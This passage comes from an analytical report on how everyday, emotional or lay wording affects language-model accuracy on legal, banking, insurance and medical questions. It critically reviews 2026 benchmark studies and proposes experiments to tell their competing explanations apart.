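So memorisation could explain a 6-point paraphrase gap, but only if a model had trained heavily on nearly all of the test questions. The bigger danger for a company is that memorisation can raise scores on both the original and the reworded questions. A bank might find that its model is 90% accurate on published exam questions and on everyday rewrites of them, and conclude that it is ready for customers. The model could be much less reliable when a customer's problem isn't in the exam.

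### Weak mastery of the task

Another explanation is that wording matters most when a model barely knows the answer. Someone who has half-learned a rule may recognise it only in a familiar sentence, while an expert will recognise it however it is worded. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on nine open models and six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science.

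One study tested each question in 24 set-ups that varied the phrasing of the prompt, the number of worked examples, the random characters added and the model's randomness setting. It counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers were the same. Across models and datasets, each extra point of accuracy was associated with 1.05 extra points of robustness, and accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 95 to 97% and robustness was 81 to 94%.

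Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a question that a model always gets right raises both its accuracy and its robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues show that the models were far more consistent than if each of the 24 answers had been an independent draw, but that is easy to achieve, since a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. Accuracy also doesn't explain some differences in robustness. The open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had nearly the same accuracy on a set of yes/no reading questions, yet the larger one was robust on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%.

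A robust model can also be wrong. The same paper includes earlier results on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data. Llama 3.1 8B got 4% of them right and had a robustness score of 63%, the highest of the 14 models listed. (That score measured how much the marks varied, and a model that nearly always gets zero varies very little.)

The accuracy lost to ordinary paraphrase probably shrinks a great deal as models improve. In the business tasks, small edits changed more replies than repetition did, by 7.6 points for GPT 5 Nano, 5.9 for GPT 5 Mini and only 2.6 for GPT 5.2. Size isn't the only factor, since the much smaller Ministral 3 8B changed fewer replies than GPT 5.2 did after the edits. Much stronger models than GPT 5.2 have come out since, and they probably lose no more than a point or two on tasks they have mastered.

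No one has yet measured how much accuracy the newest models lose to rewording, and a small loss from paraphrase would not guarantee a small loss from customers' wording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues paraphrased the instructions around each question but left the question unchanged. A paired test is needed to find out whether a model that answers 97% of Regulation E questions correctly in exam wording does as well when a customer writes "My card got stolen." Even among the film reviews, between 6% and 19% got conflicting answers across the 24 set-ups.

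### Different internal representations

A model might also represent the same claim differently depending on the register. It could then "know" a medical fact in textbook prose and fail to connect it with a patient's version. Mishra and colleagues looked for this inside four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

1. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. The colloquial versions had loose grammar and filler such as "tbh".
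2. Each model read a version and a request to say whether the answer was medically correct. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of that request.
3. They trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to separate correct answers from wrong ones using only those numbers. The training material was 400 of the questions in textbook register.
4. They tested the probe on the other 100 questions in all four registers.

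If a model represented correctness the same way in every register, the probe would work equally well on all of them. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score averaged 0.775 on textbook wording and 0.095 less on the other three registers.

In all four models, the probe's performance dropped most on clinical notes, which contain doctors' abbreviations. In three of them, it dropped least on patients' plain sentences. The size of the drop seems to depend on how far the wording is from textbook prose, and everyday language is not always the furthest from it.

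Training the probe on an equal mix of the four registers raised its performance on the three non-textbook registers by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook wording by no more than 0.03. Much of the original gap therefore came from the probe's narrow training, and the models' internal activity still contained usable information about correctness. The textbook probe's performance also fell more on other medical exams (by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another) than on other registers.

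On the 84 health-forum questions, the textbook probe scored 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller ones. The last score is close to what guessing would give, though the change of topic may explain much of the drop.

None of these figures measures how often the models answered correctly. A probe can fail on a patient's question that the model gets right. Mishra and colleagues also asked models whether an answer was correct and measured the probability they gave to "Yes", which lost only 0.063 across registers. The internal differences are real but modest, and nobody has shown that they cause wrong answers. Some failures have simpler causes, such as a model mistaking a patient's metaphor for a symptom or a search system looking for words that the right document doesn't contain.

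### Specialist training and jargon

Further training on medical text, a possible remedy if models struggle to connect everyday and professional language, brought no clear gain in the first task of *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026). The models read a patient's record and chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.1%, and UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text, scored 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

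In the second task, the models had to classify each term as either ordinary or jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms it had labelled as jargon, such as "tablet" and "addiction". The medical model was also more often wrong when it was confident.

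Given this result, a company can't assume that a specialist model will be better at telling technical language from everyday language. But the result comes from one pair of small models whose training differed in more than the amount of medical text, so it doesn't show that specialist training does harm.

The first task also suggests that everyday wording could sometimes help. Both models chose the wrong definition about a quarter of the time, although the wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one. One term in the data is "hydromyelia", a widening of the central canal of the spinal cord. A small model that can't define the word may do better with a question that describes the condition in plain English.

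## Do models stay accurate on everyday versions of legal, insurance and financial questions?

Some models stay accurate, but others don't. In a 2026 test on legal scenarios, everyday wording hardly affected one leading model's accuracy but significantly reduced another's. Results from banking and insurance are harder to interpret because researchers checked whether a model's decisions changed and had no correct answers to compare them with.

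### Legal scenarios in calm and distressed words

*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* uses scenarios from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks that researchers often use to compare models. Each scenario comes in three versions: the original expert text, a calm version in lay language, and a distressed version that the researchers generated from the calm one. They inserted each version into LegalBench's original prompt and kept the original scoring, so only the scenario's wording differed. Here is an invented example of the three versions:

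| Version | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Expert | The lessee gave written notice of the defect on 3 May and withheld rent from 1 June. |
| Calm | I wrote to my landlord on 3 May about the broken heating, and I stopped paying rent on 1 June. |
| Distressed | I can't take this any more. I WROTE to my landlord on 3 May about the broken heating and he did NOTHING, so I stopped paying rent on 1 June. |

Comparing the expert and calm versions shows the effect of lay language, and comparing the calm and distressed versions shows the effect of emotion. The distressed example also adds the fact that the landlord ignored the letter ("He did NOTHING"), which can't be inferred from the other two versions.

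The researchers tested three of the most capable models available. Accuracy hardly changed for the least affected model, but fell steadily for the most affected one as the wording moved from expert to calm to distressed. The size of the effect also varied by area of law.

This suggests that wording can still matter for strong models, since lay language affected the three strong models tested in very different ways. A company therefore can't rely on an average across models or on a rival's results with a different model. It needs to repeat the test if it changes its model, or if it starts answering questions about employment as well as tenancy.

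The researchers also examined the flips and found four patterns. In one, distress happened to help because the added emphasis made the scenario clearer. Someone who writes "I told the bank THE VERY NEXT DAY" is probably upset, but she has also emphasized the fact that decides her case. Removing emotion from customers' messages before a model reads them therefore risks losing these gains.

The test may understate the problem for customers, because the prompt around each scenario kept its legal wording. A prompt about whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, for example, identifies the rule to apply, however the scenario is worded. A customer would ask something like "Can they use what my neighbour told the police?", and the model would have to work out which rule applies.

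The test may also overstate the effect of distress. The distressed scenarios were rewritten twice and the calm ones only once, so the distressed scenarios had more chances to lose or gain a fact. Rewriting the calm scenarios again, in the same calm tone, would show how much of the decline comes from rewriting alone.

LegalBench also doesn't closely resemble customer service. Its tasks are weighted towards contracts and civil procedure, and it excludes long documents and the more ambiguous kinds of legal task. The LegalBench paper says the work could do harm if, for example, someone used its scores as the sole justification for deploying a system.

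### Exams, consultations and typing errors

Other legal tests suggest a similar pattern, but none isolates the effect of everyday vocabulary. In China, *LexRubric* (2026) reports that most strong models scored higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultations. The consultations were longer and more varied, so wording is only one possible reason for the difference.

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing lay and expert wording. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions based on Canadian court cases, half in the voice of a legal professional and half in that of a layperson. One lay question begins "Ex won't leave my house, keeps coming back in". Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers to 532 questions. Three systems then searched for relevant cases and answered from what they found.

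| Model | Expert questions | Lay questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 42.2% | 2.2 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 50.4% | 47.8% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.4% | 43.5% | −2.1 points |

The differences are small and go both ways. With only a few hundred questions of each kind, they could easily be due to chance. The variations also changed the facts or the focus of the question, so the questions are not matched pairs. The percentages are less alarming than they look because they measure the share of claims in a model's answer that the expert's answer supports. A model scores lower if it adds correct material the expert left out, and Qwen's answers averaged almost 15,000 characters.

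*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini) on the 100 LEXam questions with typing errors or filler added. It did not put the questions into lay terms. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed.

Few customers make as many typos as this test includes. One example is supposed to have a typo every four words, but six of its first 13 words contain an error, and it includes the phrase "lease select ll statements taht do nt apply". But the filler text described beautiful scenery, which is much easier for models to ignore than a customer's account of earlier arguments with the same landlord.

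The same paper describes an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted court claims from identical facts. The laypeople were worse at reporting the details that mattered legally, and they sometimes mentioned a relevant detail in a way that confused the reader. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim gave the laypeople lower ratings overall, though there were exceptions in both directions. An everyday rewrite that keeps every fact is therefore tidier than much of what real people write. (*InsufficiencyBench* tests legal questions with missing facts separately.)

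According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, as of June 2026 no known study had measured the effect of everyday wording under controlled conditions across several areas of law. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* fills part of that gap.

### Bank complaints in 36 voices

When a model handles complaints for a bank, the same facts should lead to the same outcome however the customer writes. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this on real complaints from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 voices, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location. Priest told the models to keep every fact, allegation and request.

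A model then chose an outcome for each version: no action, a non-monetary fix such as correcting the customer's records, or money. Each GPT model judged its own rewrites, and a third system, Jev, judged both sets. Jev gives a probability for each outcome instead of writing text, so Priest set Jev's threshold to award money as often as the GPT model did on the same rewrites.

| System | Versions awarded money | Chance that two versions of a complaint get different decisions about money | Complaints where the 36 versions did not all get the same decision |
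|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The chance of a different decision looks small partly because most complaints get no money in any version. The risk is higher for a customer with a good case. If GPT-4o-mini awards money for one version of a complaint, another version of the same complaint gets none about 22% of the time. (This is half of the 3.8% chance of a different decision, because either version could be the one that gets money, divided by the 8.6% chance of getting money.) For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 28%.

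Some of these disagreements, possibly a good part of them, would have happened without any rewriting, because the model's answers vary between runs. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts again on another day, 2.8% of the outcomes changed. That figure can't be subtracted from the 3.8%, because it counts changes among all three outcomes, while the 3.8% counts only decisions about money.

The choice of voice also seems to matter less than the rewording itself. Priest measured the distance between Jev's probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.091 between two rewrites in the same voice and 0.092 between two in different voices. Older, college-educated and better-off voices got slightly more generous outcomes, but each group received money at most 0.5 percentage points more often than its counterpart.

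Rewriters sometimes changed the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared originals with rewrites for 40 of the complaints. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 did so in 11.7%, but they rarely flagged the same ones. Removing every flagged rewrite, and any with different dollar amounts, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on those complaints only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so changed facts don't seem to explain most of the inconsistency, at least for that model.

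The systems' decisions did depend on the facts. Priest made two versions of each of 200 complaints, one adding a documented bank error with a financial loss and the other making the problem look like the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the stronger version. Writing style poses little risk to a customer with clear evidence of a bank error, but it is more of a risk in borderline complaints.

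Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision didn't make individual decisions noticeably more consistent. But it cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels and social classes by about 90%, measured across all three outcomes. For Jev, the age and education gaps reversed, so younger and less educated voices did slightly better than before relative to the others.

These results don't measure accuracy, because Priest had no correct outcomes to compare the decisions with. A changed decision might be a new mistake or a correction. All 36 voices, even the most educated, are also those of customers with a grievance rather than professionals such as compliance officers, so the study can't show how much accuracy a model loses between professional and everyday wording. The results also depend on a single prompt, which included the statement that only about 3% of complaints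 end in a payment.

### Everyday words with special meanings in insurance

Insurance policies often give ordinary words a special meaning, so rewriting a question in everyday words can change it without anyone noticing. The Quebec handbooks test whether a model knows insurance law, but a customer usually wants to know whether her policy covers a particular loss.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car policy that covers "vehicle damage", defined as loss or damage to the car, or to car accessories while they are in or on it. Few people would call a broken satnav vehicle damage, but this policy covers one that breaks in the car, provided it counts as an accessory, and doesn't cover one that breaks on the kitchen table. Someone who rewrites "vehicle damage" as "damage to my car" leaves out both the accessories and the condition that they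 be in or on the car. A model given that wording could reasonably tell a customer whose satnav broke in the car that she has no claim.

The policy's definition of "vehicle damage" doesn't explain what an accessory is. US judges often interpret undefined words as an ordinary English speaker would. The model therefore has to use the policy's meaning for "vehicle damage" and the everyday meaning for "accessory", but it's rarely clear from a customer's question which meaning applies to which word.

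A US appeals court heard an insurance dispute over the meaning of "landscaping". In the researchers' version of the facts, John has insurance for claims that arise from his landscaping work. He installs an in-ground trampoline for a family, their daughter gets hurt on it years later, and they sue him. The insurer's duty to pay depends on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. One of the judges in the real case asked language models this question and argued that they could help courts find a word's ordinary meaning.

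Purushothama and colleagues tested that idea on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. They asked about each scenario in nine forms and gave the questions to GPT-4 and 14 open models. The scenario and policy stayed the same. Only the form of the question changed, and a model that thinks John is covered should adjust its answer to match:

| Form of the question | Consistent answer if John is covered |
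|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | No |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes |

The models often failed to do this. Slight changes in the form of the question could lead them to completely different conclusions about coverage, and results also varied by model family and size. Purushothama and colleagues describe an earlier test of legal interpretation that used 2,000 paraphrases for each of five scenarios and also found that models were very sensitive to phrasing.

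The inconsistency is worrying for insurers because customers do ask negative questions, such as "So I'm not covered, then?" But some of these questions confuse people too. If someone asks "Is John not covered?" and hears "No", the answer could mean that he is covered or that he isn't. Wrong answers to such questions may show confusion about grammar and very little about how well a model understands insurance. The models are also old. Newer ones probably handle negation better, but they could still misinterpret a policy.

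The researchers compared the models with 1,338 American adults who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study. Agreement was moderate at best. This comparison measures how well models predict what ordinary people think a word means. An insurer's chatbot has to predict whether the company will pay, and the policy may define the word differently, so even a model that matched public opinion perfectly could mislead customers.

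### Reworded questions about Australian health rules

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which services a doctor can bill for together. These questions are more like banking or insurance questions than diagnostic ones are, because most have one correct answer that depends on the current local rule.

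Epstein gave 142 questions to 28 models. In a side experiment in July 2026, Epstein reworded 15 questions for ten of the models, ranging from Llama 4 Maverick to Claude Fable 5. The models answered consistently between 67% and 93% of the time, which corresponds to ten of the 15 questions for the least consistent model and 14 for the most consistent.

A single changed answer could easily be noise. When Epstein ran one model twice on identical questions, 2.8% of the results changed. At that rate, a model would change at least one answer out of 15 about a third of the time, even without rewording. Five changes are harder to explain as noise, unless the least consistent model also varies much more between identical runs than the one Epstein tested.

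The sample is too small to conclude much more. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 85% for the worst model and from 70% to 99% for the best, so even their ranking is uncertain. Epstein ran the check with scripts outside the benchmark's main code, so other researchers can't reproduce it from that code. The questions were written for clinicians, so the result applies to ordinary rewording, not to patients asking in their own words.

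Not knowing the current rule was a bigger problem in the main test. Epstein asked each question twice, once with the relevant rule in the prompt and once without it. Models gave at least one wrong answer in 791 cases, and in 684 of those they were wrong without the rule and right with it. Epstein also traced 153 wrong answers from the July models to their likely source. About two thirds gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, and 22% gave another country's rule.

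Everyday wording could make that second mistake more common, though Epstein didn't test this. A question that mentions the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme can only be about Australia, but someone in any country could ask "Do I need approval for this prescription?" Similarly, a customer who writes "my card got stolen" instead of mentioning "Regulation E" gives no sign that US law applies. A company can easily fix this by stating the country in its prompt. A test of everyday wording should state the country too, because otherwise errors caused by a missing location will look like errors caused by vocabulary.

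Answer keys also become unreliable when rules change. Epstein's key for one question came from a 2017 review, although the guideline had changed in 2020. Until Epstein corrected the key, the benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer. Bank fees, energy tariffs and tax thresholds change often enough to cause the same problem.

### Banking, insurance, energy, telecoms and tax

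None of these studies compares a model's accuracy on professional and customer versions of the same questions in banking, insurance, energy, telecoms or tax. The legal results show that a large effect is possible in some models, but a bank can't use them to estimate how many more customers would get a wrong answer about a stolen card.

The CFPB's complaint database would be a good starting point for banking. It contains customers' own descriptions of what went wrong, including the irrelevant details that someone rewriting a professional question would probably leave out. It also records how each bank responded, but not what the law required, so a banking lawyer would have to work out the right answer to each complaint and write a professional version of the question. Because complaints come from people who already think the bank has made a mistake, the test would also need ordinary enquiries,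 such as how long a customer has to report a missing card.

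## Why do studies of patients' own words reach opposite results?

Medicine has more tests of everyday wording than any other field, and two detailed ones from 2026 disagree. In one, all 12 models lost accuracy when patients told their own stories, by an average of 9.6 points. In the other, the accuracy of each of the five strongest models varied by less than 3 points, no matter how the patient spoke.

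The most likely reason is that the researchers rewrote the cases differently. One group turned exam cases into long personal stories, while the other mostly changed the wording of short, typical hospital cases. The strength of the models explains less than it seems to, because some of the same small models lost almost no accuracy under milder rewrites.

| | Test with a large loss | Test with almost no loss |
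|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 US exam questions | 400 hospital cases covering 35 common conditions |
| Answers | One of four options | A diagnosis in the model's own words |
| Models | 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters | Eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Professional version | About 117 words | About 116 Chinese characters |
| Patient versions | About 261 and 301 words | About 114 to 191 Chinese characters |

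### A 9.6-point loss on exam cases

*Same Illness, Different Voice* takes its cases from MedQA, a public collection of medical licensing questions, and uses a small version of Google's Gemini to retell them. Besides the clinical voice, the study uses a "socioeconomic" patient who worries about money and work, and a "cultural" patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors.

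Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural one. The models gave 26% more wrong answers in the patient voices than in the clinical one. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 8.2 to 11.0 points, so sampling chance doesn't explain it. Losses for individual models, averaged over the two patient voices, ranged from 6.4 to 14.3 points. Larger models were more accurate but did not lose less. The largest, Mistral Small 24B, fell from 75.2% in the clinical voice to 65.3% and 61.8% in the patient voices. With only 12 models, though, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit of size.

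One case concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become irritable and rude to customers, muddles his finances and struggles to find words. He has no hallucinations, and in the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. Eight of 11 models chose it when they read the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations, when they read the cultural one. The researchers conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom.

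The socioeconomic version casts doubt on that explanation. The shopkeeper says "I ain't seeing things" without mentioning phantoms or spirits, yet eight of 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia. This version also ends with the full original exam text, which states that he has no history of hallucinations.

The clinical retelling may instead have made the question easier. In the exam text, the man "sometimes behaves very rudely to the customers". In the clinical retelling, this becomes "social disinhibition" and his trouble with money becomes "executive dysfunction", both textbook signs of frontotemporal dementia. Those terms are a strong hint for a model that has only partly learned the topic.

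The same thing could have happened in other cases, because the baseline is always the clinical retelling, not the original exam text. Some of the 9.6 points may therefore come from clinical language helping the model rather than the patient's language hurting it. The gap would matter to patients either way, because a doctor who writes "disinhibition" has already done part of the diagnosis, while the model has to do all of it when a patient says "I've been acting real nasty."

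### Length, age and added details

The researchers checked three differences between the voices other than vocabulary:

- **Length.** The loss was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half. But even the shorter half is probably much longer than the clinical versions, so this check can't show what would happen at equal length.
- **Age.** Nearly every clinical version gives the patient's age as a number, but only about half of the patient versions do. On the 299 questions where both patient versions gave a number, the loss was still 8.5 points.
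- **Added details.** Most patient versions contain something new that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. Three language models counted these additions, and the loss did not grow with the number of additions on any of the three counts. On 344 questions with at most one addition in each patient version, it was 9.4 points.

Only 106 questions meet both of the last two conditions. The loss on these questions was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 10.5. That is smaller than the full effect, but the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real.

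The rewriting model sometimes mistakenly pasted the whole original question after the patient's story, as in the shopkeeper's case, which allowed another check. On 84 such questions in the socioeconomic voice, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice. Missing facts can't explain that loss, because every original sentence was there. The story may have distracted the models, or the clinical retelling may have helped them.

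The rewriting model's randomness setting was 0.25 for the clinical voice and 0.90 for the patient voices, so the researchers could not rule out an effect of that difference. They did not test a neutral retelling of similar length at the higher setting, which they would need to isolate the effect of voice.

It is also unclear how many patients talk like this. Three physicians rated the realism of the clinical voice at 4.89 out of 5, the socioeconomic voice at 4.64 and the cultural voice at 4.19, although they agreed poorly with each other. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper complains that names "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", which is arguably too fluent for someone who has much trouble finding words.

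### Almost no loss on hospital cases

Xia used real outpatient and emergency cases from a hospital in Shanghai. Each case was written in a neutral register and five others: very polite, less educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Every version was available in Chinese and English, and eight models diagnosed each one three times, giving 115,200 answers.

The fact list for each case covered when the problem began, what set it off, the main symptom, any accompanying symptoms and the important symptoms the patient did not have. If a rewrite departed from the list, the researchers rejected it and wrote another.

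The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six registers in Chinese. The English results were about as stable.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3% | 94.0% |

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the wording moved further from standard medical prose.

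Keyword scoring showed an apparent loss of 6.85 points, which came mostly from the main symptom. The program found 37.1% of the keywords from the fact lists in answers to neutral cases and 30.3% in answers to cases in the less educated register. For the main symptom, the share fell from 40.4% to 10.7%, because models tended to repeat the patient's "heavy pressure in the chest" instead of using the list's term, "retrosternal crushing pain".

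The results for the well-informed register support this explanation. The researchers had changed those versions a great deal, making them about 41% longer than the neutral ones, but the versions used precise medical terms and the keyword score stayed the same. The score was also a poor measure of lost information, because the researchers had asked the models to give a diagnosis, alternatives, next steps and warning signs, not to repeat the patient's history. Even for neutral cases, the program failed to find nearly two thirds of the keywords.

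### Where Xia's evidence is weaker

Xia set an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points for accuracy in advance. The largest difference from the neutral register was within it, at 2.67 points. But in five comparisons involving GPT-6.2 Sol or Qwen4-Max, the 95% interval extended beyond the margin, so the true difference could be as large as 4.8 points for at least one of them. The worst of the five would exceed the margin even with the narrower 90% interval. Xia responds that it is better to judge accuracy by the size of the differences, an easier standard than the one set in advance.

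A 3-point margin is also wide for models that are rarely wrong. Qwen4-Max made errors in 4.2% of cases in its best register and 7.0% in its worst. That difference is within the margin, but it is an increase of two thirds. Some of it will be luck, because these are the best and worst of six registers, but a hospital would want to know whether any of it is real.

The other main measure compares the full text of the answers. Xia calls it "semantic similarity", but it measures overlap in words or characters. In English, it counts the words of three or more letters that two answers share and divides by the number that appear in either. "Sign of a heart attack" and "no sign of a heart attack" would get a perfect score because "no" has only two letters. In Chinese, it compares pairs of neighbouring characters, so one added negation would barely change the score of a long answer. Xia rightly warns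 against using matching words to judge meaning, and that warning also applies to this measure.

On this measure, two answers to an identical case scored 0.64 on average. Changing the register lowered the score by 0.004 to 0.016, well within the 0.05 margin. Xia chose that margin because it was about three times the width of the confidence interval around the 0.64. But that width depends partly on the number of cases, so the margin doesn't show how large a change would matter to a patient.

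A review of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers is more convincing. The model's main diagnosis changed between the neutral and less educated registers in 22 of 400 cases (5.5%), and all 22 changes concerned details, such as whether a heart condition affected a single vessel. Repeating an identical case produces about as many changes. Over three runs of each case, the model gave the same main diagnosis every time in 92% of cases. If two of the three answers matched in the remaining 8%, two answers picked at random for each case would differ in about 5.3% of cases.

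There is good evidence that using everyday words instead of medical ones makes little difference to the strongest models' accuracy on cases like these. Xia limits this conclusion to common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information, which leaves out many of the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

### Model strength, missing facts or heavier rewriting?

Differences in model strength don't seem to explain the conflict, because Xia also tested three weaker models and register hardly affected them either. Gemma 3 4B scored between 63.2% and 65.6%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 82.5% and 84.3%, and MedGemma 1.5 4B between 54.1% and 57.5%. Xia left them out of the main analysis because their answers varied so much between repeats. That variation makes any single answer unreliable, but a 10-point loss should still show up in an average over 400 cases. These models were also far from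 perfect accuracy, so a lack of room to fall can't explain their stability.

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) found small models just as stable in *CLINIC*, a benchmark of medical trustworthiness in 15 languages. They reworded factual multiple-choice questions in colloquial language and gave both versions to 13 models. They report each model's average accuracy for three groups of languages, from those with plenty of training text, such as English, to those with little, such as Somali. Accuracy fell by at most 1 point across the 39 results, and in one it rose by 2.

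Several models, or close relatives of them, appear in more than one of these tests:

| Model | Loss in long patient stories | Result with milder rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.3 points | Loss of 1 point on colloquial questions |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 7.2 points | Loss of 1 point or less on colloquial questions |
| MedGemma 4B | 13.3 points | At most 3.4 points between registers on hospital cases (version 1.5) |

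Model weakness alone therefore can't explain the large loss in accuracy. It's still possible that only weak models lose this much, since no one has reported how the strongest models do on the long stories.

The colloquial test is also limited because its short factual questions are easier to reword than a patient's history. One result looks odd, too: a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored higher in the languages with the least training text (86%) than in those with the most (80%). Ghosh and colleagues call this exceptional robustness to colloquial language, but the model also scored 86% before the rewording. Easier questions or a scoring error seem more likely explanations.

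Missing facts explain little of the conflict. Both groups of researchers checked that the rewrites kept the clinical facts, and omitted ages account for only a small part of the loss on exam cases. But the facts reached the models in different forms. Xia's models received the patient's sex, age band, hospital department and type of visit in separate fields, which stayed the same in every register. A vague description of chest pain could therefore arrive labelled "cardiology", which wouldn't happen if someone typed the same words into a chatbot at home.

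The size and kind of rewrite fit the results better. In Chinese, Xia's less educated versions were about as long as the neutral ones (a median of 119 characters versus 116), while the exam stories were more than twice as long as their clinical versions. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because in English Xia's very polite versions were nearly twice as long as the neutral ones and accuracy held up. Apologies are easy to ignore, but the exam stories scatter the symptoms among debts, relatives and metaphors, so the model has to work out which parts matter.

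The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test that used the same exam material with lighter edits. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 100 MedQA questions and 100 from another medical set, and had GPT-4o mini reword each in ten ways, one of which replaced clinical terms with lay ones. They screened the rewrites with three models trained to detect whether one text implies another, then had two other language models and a clinician review those that passed. They kept 1,761 of the 2,000 rewrites.

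When Llama 3.1 8B ran at full precision, an average of 9% of its MedQA answers changed after a rewrite. Its average accuracy could therefore have fallen by at most 9 points, and probably fell by much less, because not every changed answer went from right to wrong. On the long patient stories, the same model's accuracy fell by 13.1 points. The two tests used different samples of MedQA questions, but the contrast suggests that the heavier rewriting caused much of that drop.

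Lay vocabulary still had some effect in the lighter test. Across 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, replacing clinical terms with lay ones was among the most disruptive of the ten edits, especially on MedQA. Reframing the question was often more disruptive, while expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive sentences changed fewer answers. The researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Depending on the model, 15% to 37% of MedQA questions had at least one rewording that changed whether the answer was correct.

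The screening may have made these results understate how much everyday wording reduces accuracy. A lay version that differs greatly from the original is more likely to fail a strict test of equivalent meaning, even if a doctor would accept it. The rewrites that pass are then the ones that are easiest for models.

The difficulty of the cases probably also matters. Exam writers choose wrong options that tempt candidates, so a small shift in emphasis can change a model's answer from Pick's disease to Lewy body dementia. The common conditions in Xia's study have fewer plausible wrong answers. Hard cases combined with heavy rewriting would explain all four sets of results, but no one has tested that combination directly.

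### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could combine the two designs by using one model, at one randomness setting, to write three versions of each case in both sets: a neutral paraphrase, a version that changes only the vocabulary, and a full patient story. They would also make a neutral version as long as the story, padded with harmless detail. Small and leading models would then answer every version several times in the same format.

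| Main cause | Where the accuracy gap should appear |
|---|---|
| Weak models | Mostly in the small models, for both sets of cases |
| Missing facts | Only in versions that omit a fact, and it should close once the fact is restored |
| Heavy rewriting | Mostly in the full stories, for both sets of cases |
| Hard cases | Mostly in the exam cases, even when only the vocabulary changes |

If hard cases and heavy rewriting have to occur together, the gap should be large only for exam cases told as full stories.

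The test should also include the original exam text. If models score higher on the clinical retelling than on the original, the retelling has added hints. A similar check would help with the hospital cases, where researchers could remove the department label and see whether register starts to matter.

A cheaper first step would be to run GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the 3,000 retellings the researchers have released. An accuracy loss close to 10 points would show that strong models have the problem too. A small loss would be harder to interpret, because MedQA has been public for years and a leading model may match a retelling to the original question in its training data.

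### When professional wording does worse

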